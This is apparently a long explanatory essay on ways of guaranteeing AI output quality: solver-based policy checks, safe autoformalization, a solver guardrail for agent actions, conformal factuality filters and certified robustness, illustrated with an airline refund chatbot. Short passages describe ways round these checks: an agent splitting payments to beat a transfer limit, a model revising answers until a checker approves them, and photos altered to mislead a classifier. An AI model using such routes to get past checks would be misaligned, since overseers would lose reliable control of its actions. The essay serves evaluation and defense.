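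They say they made this choice because their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any one request is to end in a wrong approval. An operator can usefully plan with that figure. If the airline expects 10,000 requests tomorrow, it can use soundness to estimate how many bad answers will go out with the checker's approval. But the airline's customers, when they read an answer labelled "verified", want to know how often such answers are wrong, and 5.6% of them are.

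An and colleagues acknowledge that a checker can score well on their soundness measure by approving little, so they also report recall. A checker that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%, and one that approved 3% of these cases at random would still score 99%, because it would wrongly approve only about 1% of them.

Soundness also depends on what share of the answers are bad before the check. A third of the cases in this test were bad, and the airline's language model might do much better or worse. The table below applies the test's rates (1.8% of bad answers approved and 14.9% of good ones) to 10,000 answers a day.

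| Bad answers before the check | Approved a day | Wrongly approved a day | Wrong share of approvals | "Soundness" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,428 | 9 | 0.6% | 99.9% |
| 33% | 1,060 | 59 | 5.6% | 99.4% |
| 50% | 837 | 90 | 10.7% | 99.1% |

If the assistant were wrong half the time, the seller could still advertise more than 99%, even though more than one in ten approved answers would be false. A buyer should also ask for the share of bad answers that are approved, which doesn't change just because bad answers become more or less common. The buyer can calculate the rest from its own error rate.

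Counting every decision separately also overstates the evidence, because the three runs of a case are not independent. If they were, the 95% upper confidence bound on the wrong-approval rate would be about 1.0%, right at the advertised limit. If repeated runs mostly agree, the evidence is closer to three or four failures in 563 cases, and the bound is about 1.5%. The test set is not public, so outsiders cannot count how many different cases the ten wrong approvals came from.

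### How much the solver adds

An and colleagues ran several rival methods on the same cases. The closest comparison is with three language models that read the policy and the answer and vote, with no logic involved.

| Method | Wrong approvals | Wrong share of approvals | Recall | "Soundness" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations | 10 | 5.6% | 14.9% | 99.4% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 27 | 7.8% | 28.0% | 98.4% |
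| Three language models as judges, unanimous | 30 | 7.6% | 32.4% | 98.2% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers | 118 | 10.8% | 86.3% | 93.0% |
| LINC, another method with a solver | 1 | 1.3% | 6.6% | 99.9% |

The solver-based product made a third as many wrong approvals as the three judges, but it also approved fewer than half as many answers. Of its approvals, 5.6% were wrong, compared with 7.6% of the judges', and the samples are too small to tell whether this difference is real. A fairer test would make the judges stricter until their recall matched the product's, at about 15%. LINC made one wrong approval, but it failed to produce a verdict in 696 of the 1,689 runs.

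Requiring three translations to agree cut the wrong approvals from 27 to 10. The remaining ten passed with full confidence because all three translations agreed. Agreement does not protect against a misreading that all three models share or a mistake in the rules they all use. Nobody had reviewed the rules in this test, so the results may be worse than a careful customer would get.

### Low recall and repeated attempts

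The system withheld approval from 85% of the good answers. An and colleagues accept this because, they argue, a false approval does far more harm than a false rejection in a regulated business. A rejected answer can also go to an employee or back to the language model for revision.

That argument is reasonable for a bank's chatbot that might promise a loan at 0% interest, but following it would be expensive for the airline. If 95% of the airline assistant's answers are good, the checker would hold back about 8,000 good answers a day at the rates measured in the test, and no airline would pay people to read them all.

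When a verdict is "Satisfiable", the language model can revise its answer. It receives one scenario in which the answer is true and one in which it is false, and it can add the missing condition. For example, the chatbot could tell the senior that $35.40 is enough only if she buys 15 credits. Three rounds of revision raised the share of "Valid" answers from 9% to 46% on human-reviewed policies from six businesses.

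But the checker decides what counts as "Valid", and a language model that can revise its answer until it passes has more chances to produce an error that the checker misses. The 99.4% comes from answers that the system checked without revision. In a separate experiment with up to ten rounds of revision, the system eventually approved an answer to one of 14 questions that people had marked as unanswerable from the document. The other methods approved answers to between 9 and 14 of them, so the system did comparatively well, but one in 14 is still much higher than one in a hundred. An airline that uses revision should measure the error rate of the final answers.

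### A refund policy that people reviewed

An and colleagues also had people correct the rules for the airline Ryanair's refund policy, which took several hours. Before the corrections, the system approved 13 of 62 test answers, 2 of them wrongly. Afterward, it approved 20, all correctly. Soundness rose from 96.8% to 100%, and recall from 25% to 45.5%.

The improvement in recall is encouraging, but the 100% is much weaker evidence than it looks. Twenty approvals without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to 14% of approvals, by the zero-failure bound. The reviewers had also already used about two thirds of the test cases while correcting the rules.

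Reviewers found that the language model had mistranslated the policy's exceptions. The policy first says that a passenger who did not travel on a flight that operated gets no refund, then later lists exceptions, such as denied boarding. The model translated both passages as rules without exceptions, so a passenger who was denied boarding was both entitled and not entitled to a refund. The system reported "Impossible" and showed the two rules, so the reviewers could correct them.

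Other problems were in the policy itself. It offers a refund for a delay of at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether a passenger who took the delayed flight can claim one. No translation can be faithful on this point until the airline decides. Trying to write the rules was still useful here because it forced somebody to make that decision.

An and colleagues list further limitations. Numerical tables, cross-references and unstated assumptions are hard to translate, as are vague pronouns and time limits. A check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average. They also warn that the answers they altered mechanically may not resemble the mistakes language models make, so it is risky to apply any of the rates above to the airline. AWS says the product supports only US English and offers no protection against prompt injection.

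### Choosing a translation that errs on the strict side

Even if a translation can't be proved right, it might be possible to ensure that its errors are harmless. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, AWS, November 2026) pursues this idea. The rule a company enforces doesn't have to match the intended policy exactly to be safe, as long as it permits only what the policy permits. A rule that is too strict causes inconvenience but doesn't let violations through, as a rule that is too loose would.

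One method has a language model translate a sentence into about ten candidate formulas. A solver then orders them by strictness, which it can do with certainty because it compares the formulas only with each other. The search starts with the strictest formula and moves to a looser one only if a language model judges this to be safe.

The judge answers a narrow question at each step. Take the five-hour delay. The strict candidate A permits a refund if the delay was at least five hours and the customer did not travel. The looser candidate B drops the condition about travelling. The solver works out which cases B permits and A does not:

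extra cases = B and not A

These are customers who travelled after a delay of at least five hours. The judge only has to decide whether refunding them complies with the policy. If it doesn't, the search stays at A.

The safety theorem follows from this design. Every refund that B permits is either one that A permits or one of the extra cases. If the refunds under A and the extra cases all comply with the policy, so does everything B permits. The same argument applies to every later step. The search formally begins with a rule that permits nothing, which is safe. So if the judge never accepts a step it should reject, the final rule is safe, however poor the candidates were. Wrongly rejecting a step only leaves the rule stricter than necessary. Acar and Goldweber checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument.

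The theorem therefore depends on how the judge, a learned model, reads an English sentence. Acar and Goldweber write that "no proof can show that a formula captures an English sentence."

The method was tested on 64 safety rules for cloud systems, such as a requirement to keep logs. For 44 of them, all the candidate formulas meant the same thing, so there was nothing to choose. An expert judged the other 20 after deploying real configurations to see what each rule should permit. The method chose a safe formula for all 20 and matched the expert's choice for 18. Taking the most common candidate gave an unsafe formula in 5 cases, and letting a language model pick the most consistent candidate did so in 2.

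In another comparison, the same judge assessed each candidate as a whole instead of one step at a time. Assessing candidates whole was unsafe in 5 cases and rejected every candidate in 6 more. This is good evidence that the narrow questions help, but 20 successes are again consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%.

In a larger test of 152 further rules, many of them altered versions of the original 64, reviewers confirmed that the judge had made three unsafe choices. Two concerned a setting that must have the value "ENABLED" to encrypt data. The judge chose a formula that also accepted lowercase "enabled", because it treated capitalisation as irrelevant. The cloud service recognises only the capitals, so a configuration could pass the check and leave the data unencrypted.

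The true number is probably higher than three, because people inspected only the 13 choices that a language model had flagged. The same model had also written the candidates and judged the steps, so a single misreading could have affected all three tasks.

In the other ten flagged cases, none of the candidates was strict enough, and the method should have reported that it had no safe formula. But the tested software skips the check on its starting point, so it returned a formula that was too loose. Acar and Goldweber count the method as safe in 149 of 152 cases (98.0%) if these ten count as refusals, and in 139 (91.4%) if they are scored by what the program returned. The second figure is the relevant one for anyone considering installing the program. These cases also show that a machine-checked proof about a method doesn't extend to software that omits one of the method's steps.

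Acar and Goldweber also tested how well the theorem's assumption holds. In the 20-case study, the judge had accepted 30 steps. Taking the expert's formula as the correct translation, a solver could determine whether 23 of them were right, and 22 were. The wrong one did not affect the final choice, but the theorem requires a judge that never wrongly accepts a step, and this judge wrongly accepted at least one. The theorem shows which of this model's errors matter, but only testing can show how often they occur.

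### A theorem about agents with the same gap

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a solver to an agent's actions instead of its answers. The agent must submit each action in a strict format with named fields. Ordinary code translates the fields into logic, and the solver checks whether the action is consistent with the current state and fixed safety rules. If it is not, the system blocks the action.

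In the main example, an agent can transfer at most $500 a day. The state records the total already sent, so the system stops an agent from exceeding the limit by splitting a large payment into small ones. The airline's $50 rule lacks this protection. A second rule in the example stops an agent without the required privileges from changing the limit.

The theorem is that every state the agent can reach obeys the safety rules. The proof is by induction. The starting state obeys the rules. If the solver finds a contradiction, the system blocks the action and the state stays the same. If it finds none, the action goes ahead, and the new state obeys the rules because the solver's check included them.

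The last step relies on an assumption that Wu and colleagues call "Structured Intent Fidelity". In the proof, this means that the real action does what its translation describes and nothing else. If a transfer tool also charges a fee that the translation leaves out, the total can exceed $500 even though every step passes the solver's check.

A second condition is that the submitted fields must fix every value the rules mention. Wu and colleagues need this because they let an action proceed if it *can* be consistent with the rules. This is a weaker test than the one in Amazon's product, where the corresponding verdict, "Satisfiable", does not count as approval. If an order left out the amount, the solver could choose one that fits the limit. The strict format is there to prevent this, so the proof depends on the format requiring every such value.

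In the transfer tests, the system made no mistakes with any of the five language models that produced usable runs, and in a separate 12-round simulation it kept an agent from sending confidential data out of a company. Wu and colleagues present these tests as illustrations of the mechanism, not as a measured failure rate. They also write that the system proves its stated rules aren't violated, which doesn't prove that the agent behaves safely. If no rule forbids paying a refund into a stranger's account, the agent can make that payment and still pass the solver's check.

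Still, the assumption is easier to defend here than in Amazon's product. No language model takes part in the translation, and engineers can read the code that turns a field into a formula. They can also have the payment service execute the very fields that the solver checked. What remains is mostly ordinary engineering. (Proofs about a neural network's own numbers are a separate method, and they avoid translating English altogether.)

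### The promise such a system allows

In all three systems, the proof removes mistakes in reasoning from the rules to the conclusion, so the total error rate depends on the translation. The gain can be large where the reasoning is hard, as in the park example, where two capable language models overlooked the credits, but it is small where the policy is simple and customers' letters are confusing. Before buying a solver, the airline could count how many of a hundred past mistakes by its assistant came from misapplied rules and how many from misread facts.

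If the airline uses Amazon's product, it can promise something about every input and something else about an average. The promise about every input could read:

"Whenever our system marks a conclusion as proved, that conclusion follows from version 12 of our refund rules and the facts listed beside it."

The solver supports this promise if it has no faults and the airline's code applies the mark only to "Valid" verdicts. To keep the promise accurate, the airline should show the customer the conclusion and the facts the solver used, in fixed sentences that ordinary code fills in: "Your flight left nine hours late. You did not travel. You are entitled to a refund." A customer who did travel can then correct the mistake. If the airline shows the language model's own wording instead, the promise also depends on the translation of that wording. The airline can take the length of the delay from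 its flight records, which removes one more translation.

The people who reviewed version 12 of the rules have to judge whether it matches the published policy, and the airline should name who approved it and when.

To support the promise about an average, the airline must test the system as it would any learned checker. The promise might read: "In a random sample of last month's requests, at most 1% of the answers we marked as proved gave a customer the wrong result, with 95% confidence, and the system answered 40% of requests without an employee." The 1% is a share of approvals, which is the figure that matters to the person reading the answer. To support it, the airline would need about 300 randomly chosen approvals without an error, or more if it finds some. It would need a new sample whenever the rules, a variable's description or the translating models change, so it should ask AWS whether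 it announces model changes in advance.

The solver does make this test easier. For each verdict, the system records the premises, the conclusion and the rules it used. An employee checking an answer can compare the premises with the customer's letter instead of redoing the calculation.

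## Conformal prediction: a promised success rate on average

A test measures how often the airline's refund assistant fails. With conformal prediction, the airline chooses the failure rate first, and a short calculation determines how cautious the system must be to achieve it. The system becomes more cautious by listing more possible answers or giving a shorter text, and the model itself doesn't improve. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the method as needing no assumptions about the model and minimal ones about the data, which makes it attractive for language models. But the promised rate is an average over all cases, so it can be accurate even if some customers get far worse answers than others.

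### Turning probabilities into a list of answers

Suppose the airline wants a learned model to decide which clause of the refund policy applies to a customer's letter. The model gives every clause a probability, but these probabilities can be unreliable, as Jev's overconfidence on banking messages showed. Split conformal prediction, the most common version of the method, uses the probabilities to produce a list of clauses that includes the right one at a chosen rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) breaks the procedure into four steps, which the airline would carry out as follows if it allowed an error of 10%.

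1. Take a measure of the model's uncertainty, here the probability it gives each clause.

2. Turn this into a score that is high when the letter and the clause fit badly. A simple choice is 1 minus the clause's probability.

3. Set a threshold from a calibration set, which consists of labelled cases that the model did not see in training. Employees determine the right clause for 999 past letters, and software computes the score of the right clause for each letter. The 900th smallest of these scores becomes the threshold. Suppose it is 0.83.

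4. For each new letter, list every clause with a score of at most 0.83, which means a probability of at least 17%.

If the model gives "delay" 55%, "denied boarding" 30% and every other clause less than 10%, the list contains those two clauses, and an employee can choose between them. For a clearer letter, the list may contain only one clause, and the assistant can continue without help.

### Why the right clause is on the list 90% of the time

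The proof compares 1,000 scores: those of the right clauses for the 999 calibration letters, and that of the right clause for the new letter, which nobody knows yet. It assumes that these scores are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Random draws from one population satisfy this. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. (Ties can only make the list longer, so the proof can ignore them.)

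The list contains the right clause if the new score has rank 900 or lower, because at most 899 calibration scores are then below it, so it is no higher than the 900th smallest. At any higher rank, at least 900 calibration scores are below it, and the right clause is missing. The probability that the list contains the right clause is therefore 900/1,000, or 90%.

With n calibration cases and an allowed error of α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The same argument gives

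probability that the list contains the right answer = k/(n + 1)

which is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). Statisticians call this rate marginal coverage, because it averages over all the cases that might come.

The argument uses only ranks, so it works for any model and any score. Even random scores would give 90% coverage, because the list would then contain about 90% of all the clauses. A better model makes the lists shorter. The calibration letters must stay out of the training data. A model usually does better on cases it has already seen, so the letters' scores would be too low, and so would the threshold.

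### What one calibration set can support

The 90% is also an average over possible sets of calibration letters. The airline has only one set, and once it has fixed the threshold, the true coverage is a fixed number near 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of this number across calibration sets. For 999 cases and a 10% error rate, it is Beta(900, 100), with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points. Nearly half of all calibration sets would therefore give slightly less than 90%, and about one in fifty would give less than 88%.

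With a higher threshold, the airline can get a promise in the two-number form and be 95% confident that coverage is at least 90% with its own calibration set. By the same formula, the 916th smallest score is enough. The higher threshold makes the lists a little longer.

Very small error rates need very large calibration sets. An allowed error of 1 in 100,000 requires at least 99,999 calibration cases. With fewer, k is larger than n, so there is no kth score to use, and the only valid list is the one that contains every clause.

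With 99,999 calibration cases, the threshold is the largest score. The guarantee holds on average, but the failure rate for that particular threshold still has a 37% chance of being above 1 in 100,000. This chance follows the same formula as a test without failures, so conformal prediction also needs about 300,000 cases for 95% confidence that the failure rate is that low.

### Deleting doubtful claims from a text

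Free text has too many possible answers to list. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) avoids this problem by using the fact that a vaguer statement covers more possibilities. For example, "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is true wherever in Kentucky he was born. A system can therefore become more cautious by removing detail instead of listing answers.

In conformal factuality, a language model splits an answer into separate claims, and each claim gets a confidence score. The score that worked best in tests came from generating five more answers to the same question and counting how many repeat the claim. For each calibration answer, people mark the false claims, and software finds the lowest cutoff that would have removed all of them. The threshold is the kth smallest of these cutoffs. In a new answer, the software deletes every claim that scores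 below the threshold, and a language model combines the remaining claims into a text.

For example, the refund assistant might write that a flight left nine hours late, that the customer is entitled to a refund, and that the money will arrive within three days. If the first claim appears in all five extra answers, the second in four and the third in one, a threshold of three removes only the claim about when the money will arrive.

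The proof is the same as before, because the cutoff the new answer needs is equally likely to have any rank. With probability at least 1 − α, every remaining claim is true. This is stricter than requiring 90% of the claims to be true, because a single false claim makes the whole answer a failure.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 hand-labelled answers from each of three sources. For short biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from roughly 25% to 80%, and the method deleted about half the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, and the method deleted a quarter of the claims. For mathematics problems, the gain was similar, and the method deleted about 10% of the claims.

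They repeatedly split the 50 answers in half, using one half to set the threshold and the other to check it. The average result was close to the target, but a single split could miss it by a lot, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. A vendor who calibrates on 25 answers and promises an 80% success rate could easily deliver 70%.

The guarantee also assumes that the language model that joins the claims into the final text neither adds nor removes any. This is an assumption about learned behaviour. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing the separate claims beside the text. The airline could instead display only the claims, which ordinary code can do.

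### How much text survives

Later methods try to keep more of the text at the same promised rate. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that the original method deletes too much because it sets its threshold using only the highest-scoring false claim in each answer. The paper's method, MACI, has three language models estimate the probability that each claim is true and combines their estimates into one probability per claim. It then multiplies these probabilities together, starting with the most probable claim, and keeps adding claims until the product would fall below a calibrated threshold. For example, if the first three claims have probabilities of 99%, 98% and 95%, the product is 92%, and a fourth claim at 90% would reduce it to 83%. On medical questions with a 90% target, MACI kept 50% of the claims, compared with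 2% for the original method and 31% for an improved version from 2024.

Deleting one step in a chain of reasoning can leave later steps without support, so some methods keep a step only if they also keep every step it depends on. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026) trained a scoring model for this purpose in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*. In one of their examples, a correct 12-step solution used Vieta's formulas, a less common technique. Newly generated answers rarely repeated those steps, so an older method that counts repetitions deleted all 12. The trained model, whose scores also depend on how the steps are connected, kept nine.

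Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, apply the threshold while the model is still writing and stop generation when the score crosses it. Their proof requires that the score never fall as the text gets longer. They add a penalty for each step to ensure this, but they cannot compute how large the penalty must be for all inputs, so they estimate it from the calibration data. Their guarantee therefore depends on the estimated penalty being large enough, a condition that Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee does not have.

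The table also includes a method from *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) that adjusts the threshold to each question.

| Method | Material | Promised rate | Share of the text kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noh and colleagues | Medical answers, mainly from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 90% | 50% of claims |
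| Noh and colleagues | The same | 95% | 30% of claims |
| Noh and colleagues | Biographies | 90% | 25% of claims |
| Rubashevskii and colleagues | Texts on eight topics from two small models | 80% | 8–21% of claims, depending on the topic |
| Wang and colleagues | Mathematics and general questions | 90% | 25–35% of steps |
| Wang and colleagues | The same | 95% | 14–22% of steps |
| Hittesdorf and colleagues | Competition mathematics | 97% | About 24% of steps |

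When the promised rate was high, the methods usually removed most of the text. In the tests by Rubashevskii and colleagues, the method removed about 82% of the correct claims along with the false ones. The rows come from different models and tasks, so they don't show which method is best.

These losses are partly due to the many errors in the original texts, none of which came from a leading model of late 2026. If 95% of the refund assistant's answers already contain no false claim, a promise of 90% requires no deletions. A promise of 99% would require the filter to repair four fifths of the bad answers, and how much good text it deletes in doing so depends on how well the scores separate false claims from true ones.

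If the filter deletes everything in an answer, that answer counts as a success because it contains no false claim. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that high targets often led to empty or uninformative answers. They recommend also reporting the share of answers that are not empty and the success rate among those. For example, if the filter empties 40% of answers and 10% of all answers still contain a false claim, one in six of the non-empty answers that customers read contains a false claim.

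Chen and colleagues also note that a filter can only remove claims, so it can't supply a fact that the model left out. It can also create an omission. If the assistant writes "You are entitled to a refund" and "This applies only if you did not travel", and the filter deletes the second sentence, the first may be judged true and still mislead the customer. The people who label the calibration answers should therefore judge each claim as it would read alone.

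### Customers for whom the average is wrong

Suppose 80% of the airline's customers write in English and get coverage of 97%, while the other 20% write in other languages and get 62%. The average is 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 62% = 90%, so the promise holds. At 10,000 requests a day, customers who write in English see 240 failures and the others see 760.

Such gaps appear in practice. Rubashevskii and colleagues calibrated one threshold for eight topics, with a target coverage of 80%. Average coverage was close to the target for both models they tested, but it varied by topic. With Mistral 7B, it was 86% for texts about inventions and 73% for texts about landmarks. With Gemma 3 12B, it ranged from 88% for films to 65% for artworks.

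The conformal method can also create a weak group. The airline will probably act automatically when the list has one clause and send longer lists to an employee. Suppose half of the lists have one clause and are right 82% of the time, while the longer ones are right 98% of the time. The average is again 90%, but the airline is acting automatically on the less reliable half. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring coverage separately for lists of different lengths.

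Ideally, the success rate would be at least 90% for each individual input, which is called conditional coverage. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) explains that no method can achieve this exactly with a finite calibration set without further assumptions. A particular letter has probably never arrived before, so unless we assume that similar letters behave similarly, the other 999 letters give no information about it. Only a list of all the clauses would then be safe.

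Coverage can be guaranteed for each group. The airline calibrates separately for each language and uses the threshold for the new letter's language. The proof then applies within each group. When Rubashevskii and colleagues did this for their eight topics, coverage was between 79% and 81% for every topic.

Promising a success rate for each language requires more labelling. Twenty languages with 999 letters each would need about 20,000 labelled letters. The minimum for a 10% error rate is nine letters per language, but the actual coverage would then have a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. The airline also has to choose the groups in advance, and a promise for each language doesn't guarantee the same success rate for elderly customers or those with unusual tickets.

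Ye and colleagues offer a more flexible guarantee that covers any group a chosen set of features can describe, including groups that overlap. But their method returns several complete answers, and the guarantee is that at least one of them is correct, so someone still has to choose among them.

Rubashevskii and colleagues instead train a small model to predict how strict the threshold should be for each question, so the method doesn't need to know the question's topic. With Mistral, this reduced the average deviation from the target from 3.6 percentage points to 0.9. It did not increase deletions overall, but training the small model took 30% of the data, and the results varied more between splits. The method guarantees only the overall average, and the improvement for each topic was observed in tests.

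### When the customers or the model change

Exchangeability fails if new requests differ from the calibration cases in a way that affects the scores. A storm might bring a month of unusual claims, or the airline might open a route to Brazil. People who look for requests that the system gets wrong also break the assumption. Switching to a new language model breaks it too, because the new model's answers have different errors and scores. The airline then has to run the new model on the calibration requests, label its answers and compute a new threshold.

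Noh and colleagues deliberately created such a change by calibrating MACI on easier medical questions and testing it on harder ones. Coverage in three groups of answers fell to between 65% and 77%, below the 80% target. Chen and colleagues also found that the guarantee is not robust to such shifts, and concluded that the calibration data must closely match the conditions of use.

One remedy is to give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new requests. Noh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to estimate how much more common each kind of question was in the new population, then resampled the calibration set to match. With a target of 90%, this raised coverage in the three groups from 82–88% to 89–94%. But it reduced the share of claims kept from 57% to 35% in one group and from 55% to 27% in another. With a target of 80%, coverage in two of the three groups was still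 only 75% and 76%.

Weighting also requires some overlap between old and new requests, so it can't account for Portuguese letters if the calibration set contains none. It assumes that only the mix of requests has changed. If the airline changes its refund policy, the old labels are wrong and weighting can't correct them.

Another remedy is to adjust the threshold continually. Hittesdorf and colleagues mention adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021. After employees check an answer, the system updates the allowed error that it uses to set the threshold:

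new allowed error = old allowed error + γ × (target error − e)

Here e is 1 if the latest answer was wrong and 0 if it was right, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.01, each failure lowers the allowed error by 0.9 percentage points and each success raises it by 0.1. If the allowed error falls to zero, the system withholds every answer until the allowed error rises. The allowed error therefore can't fall far below zero, which limits the total number of failures. If the allowed error starts at 10%, the failure rate over T checked answers can exceed the target by at most about 11/T, or 1.1 percentage points after 1,000 answers.

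This bound does not require exchangeability and holds even if an attacker chooses every request. But it covers only the answers that employees check, and it limits only the average over time. After a sudden change, the assistant can give a long run of wrong answers before the threshold adjusts, and then send nearly everything to employees to compensate. Adjusting the threshold also takes labour for as long as the system runs. Hittesdorf and colleagues describe extending this method to chains of reasoning as an open problem.

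### Labels that come from another model

The guarantee assumes that the calibration labels are correct. If a language model assigns them, the guarantee is about what that model would mark as true. Several of the studies above used a language model to label most of their claims because human labeling is slow. Rubashevskii and colleagues used GPT-4o and compared its labels with human judgments on only 40 claims. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026), a study of image descriptions, used GPT-5.4 to label two of its three datasets. A person who reviewed 372 of those claims agreed with 86% of the labels.

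Random mistakes in the labels mostly make the system more cautious. If a labeller wrongly marks a well-supported claim as false, the filter needs a higher threshold to remove it. *SCOPE* (2026), which uses conformal methods to decide when to trust a language model's choice between two answers, reports a similar effect. With a target of 10%, the error rate stayed below the target at every level of random noise, but with 20% of the labels wrong, many configurations answered almost nothing.

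However, a labelling model's mistakes are unlikely to be random. If it makes the same factual error as the model that wrote the answers, it will mark the resulting false claims as true, and the threshold will be too low. Suppose 3% of filtered answers contain false claims, all of which the labeller marks as true. The actual success rate may then be 87% instead of the promised 90%, and nothing in the calibration data would reveal the difference.

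The airline can avoid this problem by having employees label 999 answers, which would take only about 33 hours at two minutes per answer. As in ordinary testing, two employees should label some of the same answers.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues also show how much adding a confidence level can weaken the promise. They wanted to limit the average share of false claims to 10%, with 90% confidence over the choice of calibration set. But their software selects the best of up to 20,000 possible thresholds, and the proof has to allow for the chance that one of them looks good by luck. With 400 calibration images, the proof can only guarantee a limit of 17%.

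### What the vendor may sign

A vendor who has calibrated a claim filter for the airline could sign this:

"Your staff labelled 999 answers to requests drawn at random from March, and we used those answers to calibrate the filter. For another request from the same population, with the same model and settings, the probability is at least 90% that the filtered answer contains no claim your staff would mark as false. This probability is an average over requests and over the choice of calibration answers. In a separate test, the filter deleted 30% of claims and left 12% of answers empty."

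The last sentence needs its own test, because the theorem doesn't limit how much the filter deletes. If the vendor has calibrated separately for each language, it can add that the 90% applies to each one.

The vendor cannot truthfully promise that "every answer you receive is at least 90% certain to be correct." A customer who writes in Portuguese may belong to a group with 62% coverage. Empty answers also helped the filter reach 90%, but customers don't receive those, so the rate among the answers they do receive may be below 90%. And an answer with no false claims can still omit the condition that decides whether the customer gets any money.

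## Certified robustness: a promise about small changes to an input

A learned model can classify one photo correctly and misclassify another that looks identical to a person. Conformal prediction doesn't protect against this, because its guarantee is an average over ordinary requests. A robustness certificate guarantees that the model's output stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given one, including inputs designed to mislead the model.

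Most research on certificates concerns photos, so suppose customers send the airline photos of documents and a learned model sorts them into boarding passes, receipts and doctors' notes. To a computer, a photo is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The usual distance between two photos is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. Turning one pixel of a photo from black to white changes three of its numbers from 0 to 1, so the new photo is at a distance of √3, about 1.7, from the original.

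### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing produces certificates for a model of any design. Other researchers first proposed it with weaker guarantees. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) then proved the exact distance it can certify. The method has four steps.

1. Make many copies of the photo and add random noise to every number in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

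2. Let the model classify every copy, and take the most common answer.

3. Use the votes to calculate p, a lower confidence bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer.

4. If p is above one half, certify the answer for every photo within this radius, and otherwise abstain:

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is 1 for a probability of 84% and 2 for 97.7%, so with σ = 0.5 the radii are 0.5 and 1.0.

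To see where the formula comes from, suppose someone changes the photo by a distance d. The noisy copies of the changed photo form the same cloud as before, moved by d. If d is small compared with σ, the two clouds overlap heavily, and the model can't give very different answers to them. Cohen and colleagues worked out which model would lose the most votes. It divides all possible photos with a flat boundary at right angles to the change, and after the change it gives the winning answer with probability

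Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. This stays above one half as long as d is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Every other model with the same p does at least as well, so the proof needs no information about the model's internals.

If σ = 0.5 and all 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the formula for a test without failures gives p = 0.001^(1/100,000), or 99.993%, at 99.9% confidence. Φ⁻¹(p) is then 3.81 and the radius is 1.9, slightly more than the 1.7 for a single pixel. A change of 1.9 spread evenly over a photo of 224 by 224 pixels moves each number by about 1.25 of the usual 255 brightness steps. The noise is about a hundred times larger, with a typical total distance of 194.

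This is the largest radius any photo can get from 100,000 copies. If a million copies all agreed, the radius would rise only to 2.2. If 1% of the 100,000 copies get a different answer, the radius falls to 1.1.

The certificate is statistical because it depends on a random sample of noise. At 99.9% confidence, the procedure has up to a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius, so an airline that certifies 10,000 photos a day might issue up to ten false certificates a day on average. Cohen and colleagues use 100 copies to pick the winning answer and 100,000 fresh ones to estimate p, for the same reason that engineers need fresh cases to test a prompt after choosing it.

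The certificate also applies to the vote over all possible noise, which nobody can compute exactly. In live use, the software takes a small sample of votes and abstains when the result is close. In a test on ImageNet, a standard collection of photos in 1,000 categories, it abstained on 12% of photos when it sampled 100 noisy copies of each, and on 1% when it sampled 10,000. A change within the radius can't alter the true winner, but it can make the vote close enough for the software to abstain. The airline could therefore promise the same answer or no answer, with a small stated chance of error in each vote.

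### Certificates for wrong answers

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a model that is confidently wrong about a photo stays confidently wrong throughout the certified region. A model that called every document a receipt would get a certificate for every photo, because its answer would never change.

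In practice, certified predictions are often wrong. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) applied randomized smoothing to ImageNet with a small radius of 0.14. The method certified its predictions for 70% of the photos, but only 56% of the photos were both certified and correctly classified, so one in five certified predictions was wrong.

*Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague et al., 2025) argues that a certificate also cannot show whether someone altered the photo before it arrived. If the airline knows that nobody could have changed the photo by more than 0.5, a certificate with that radius shows that the original would have received the same answer. But a larger change may have produced a wrong answer, and that answer can also have a certificate.

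### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test photos that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. This rate is measured on a test set, so it may differ on other photos.

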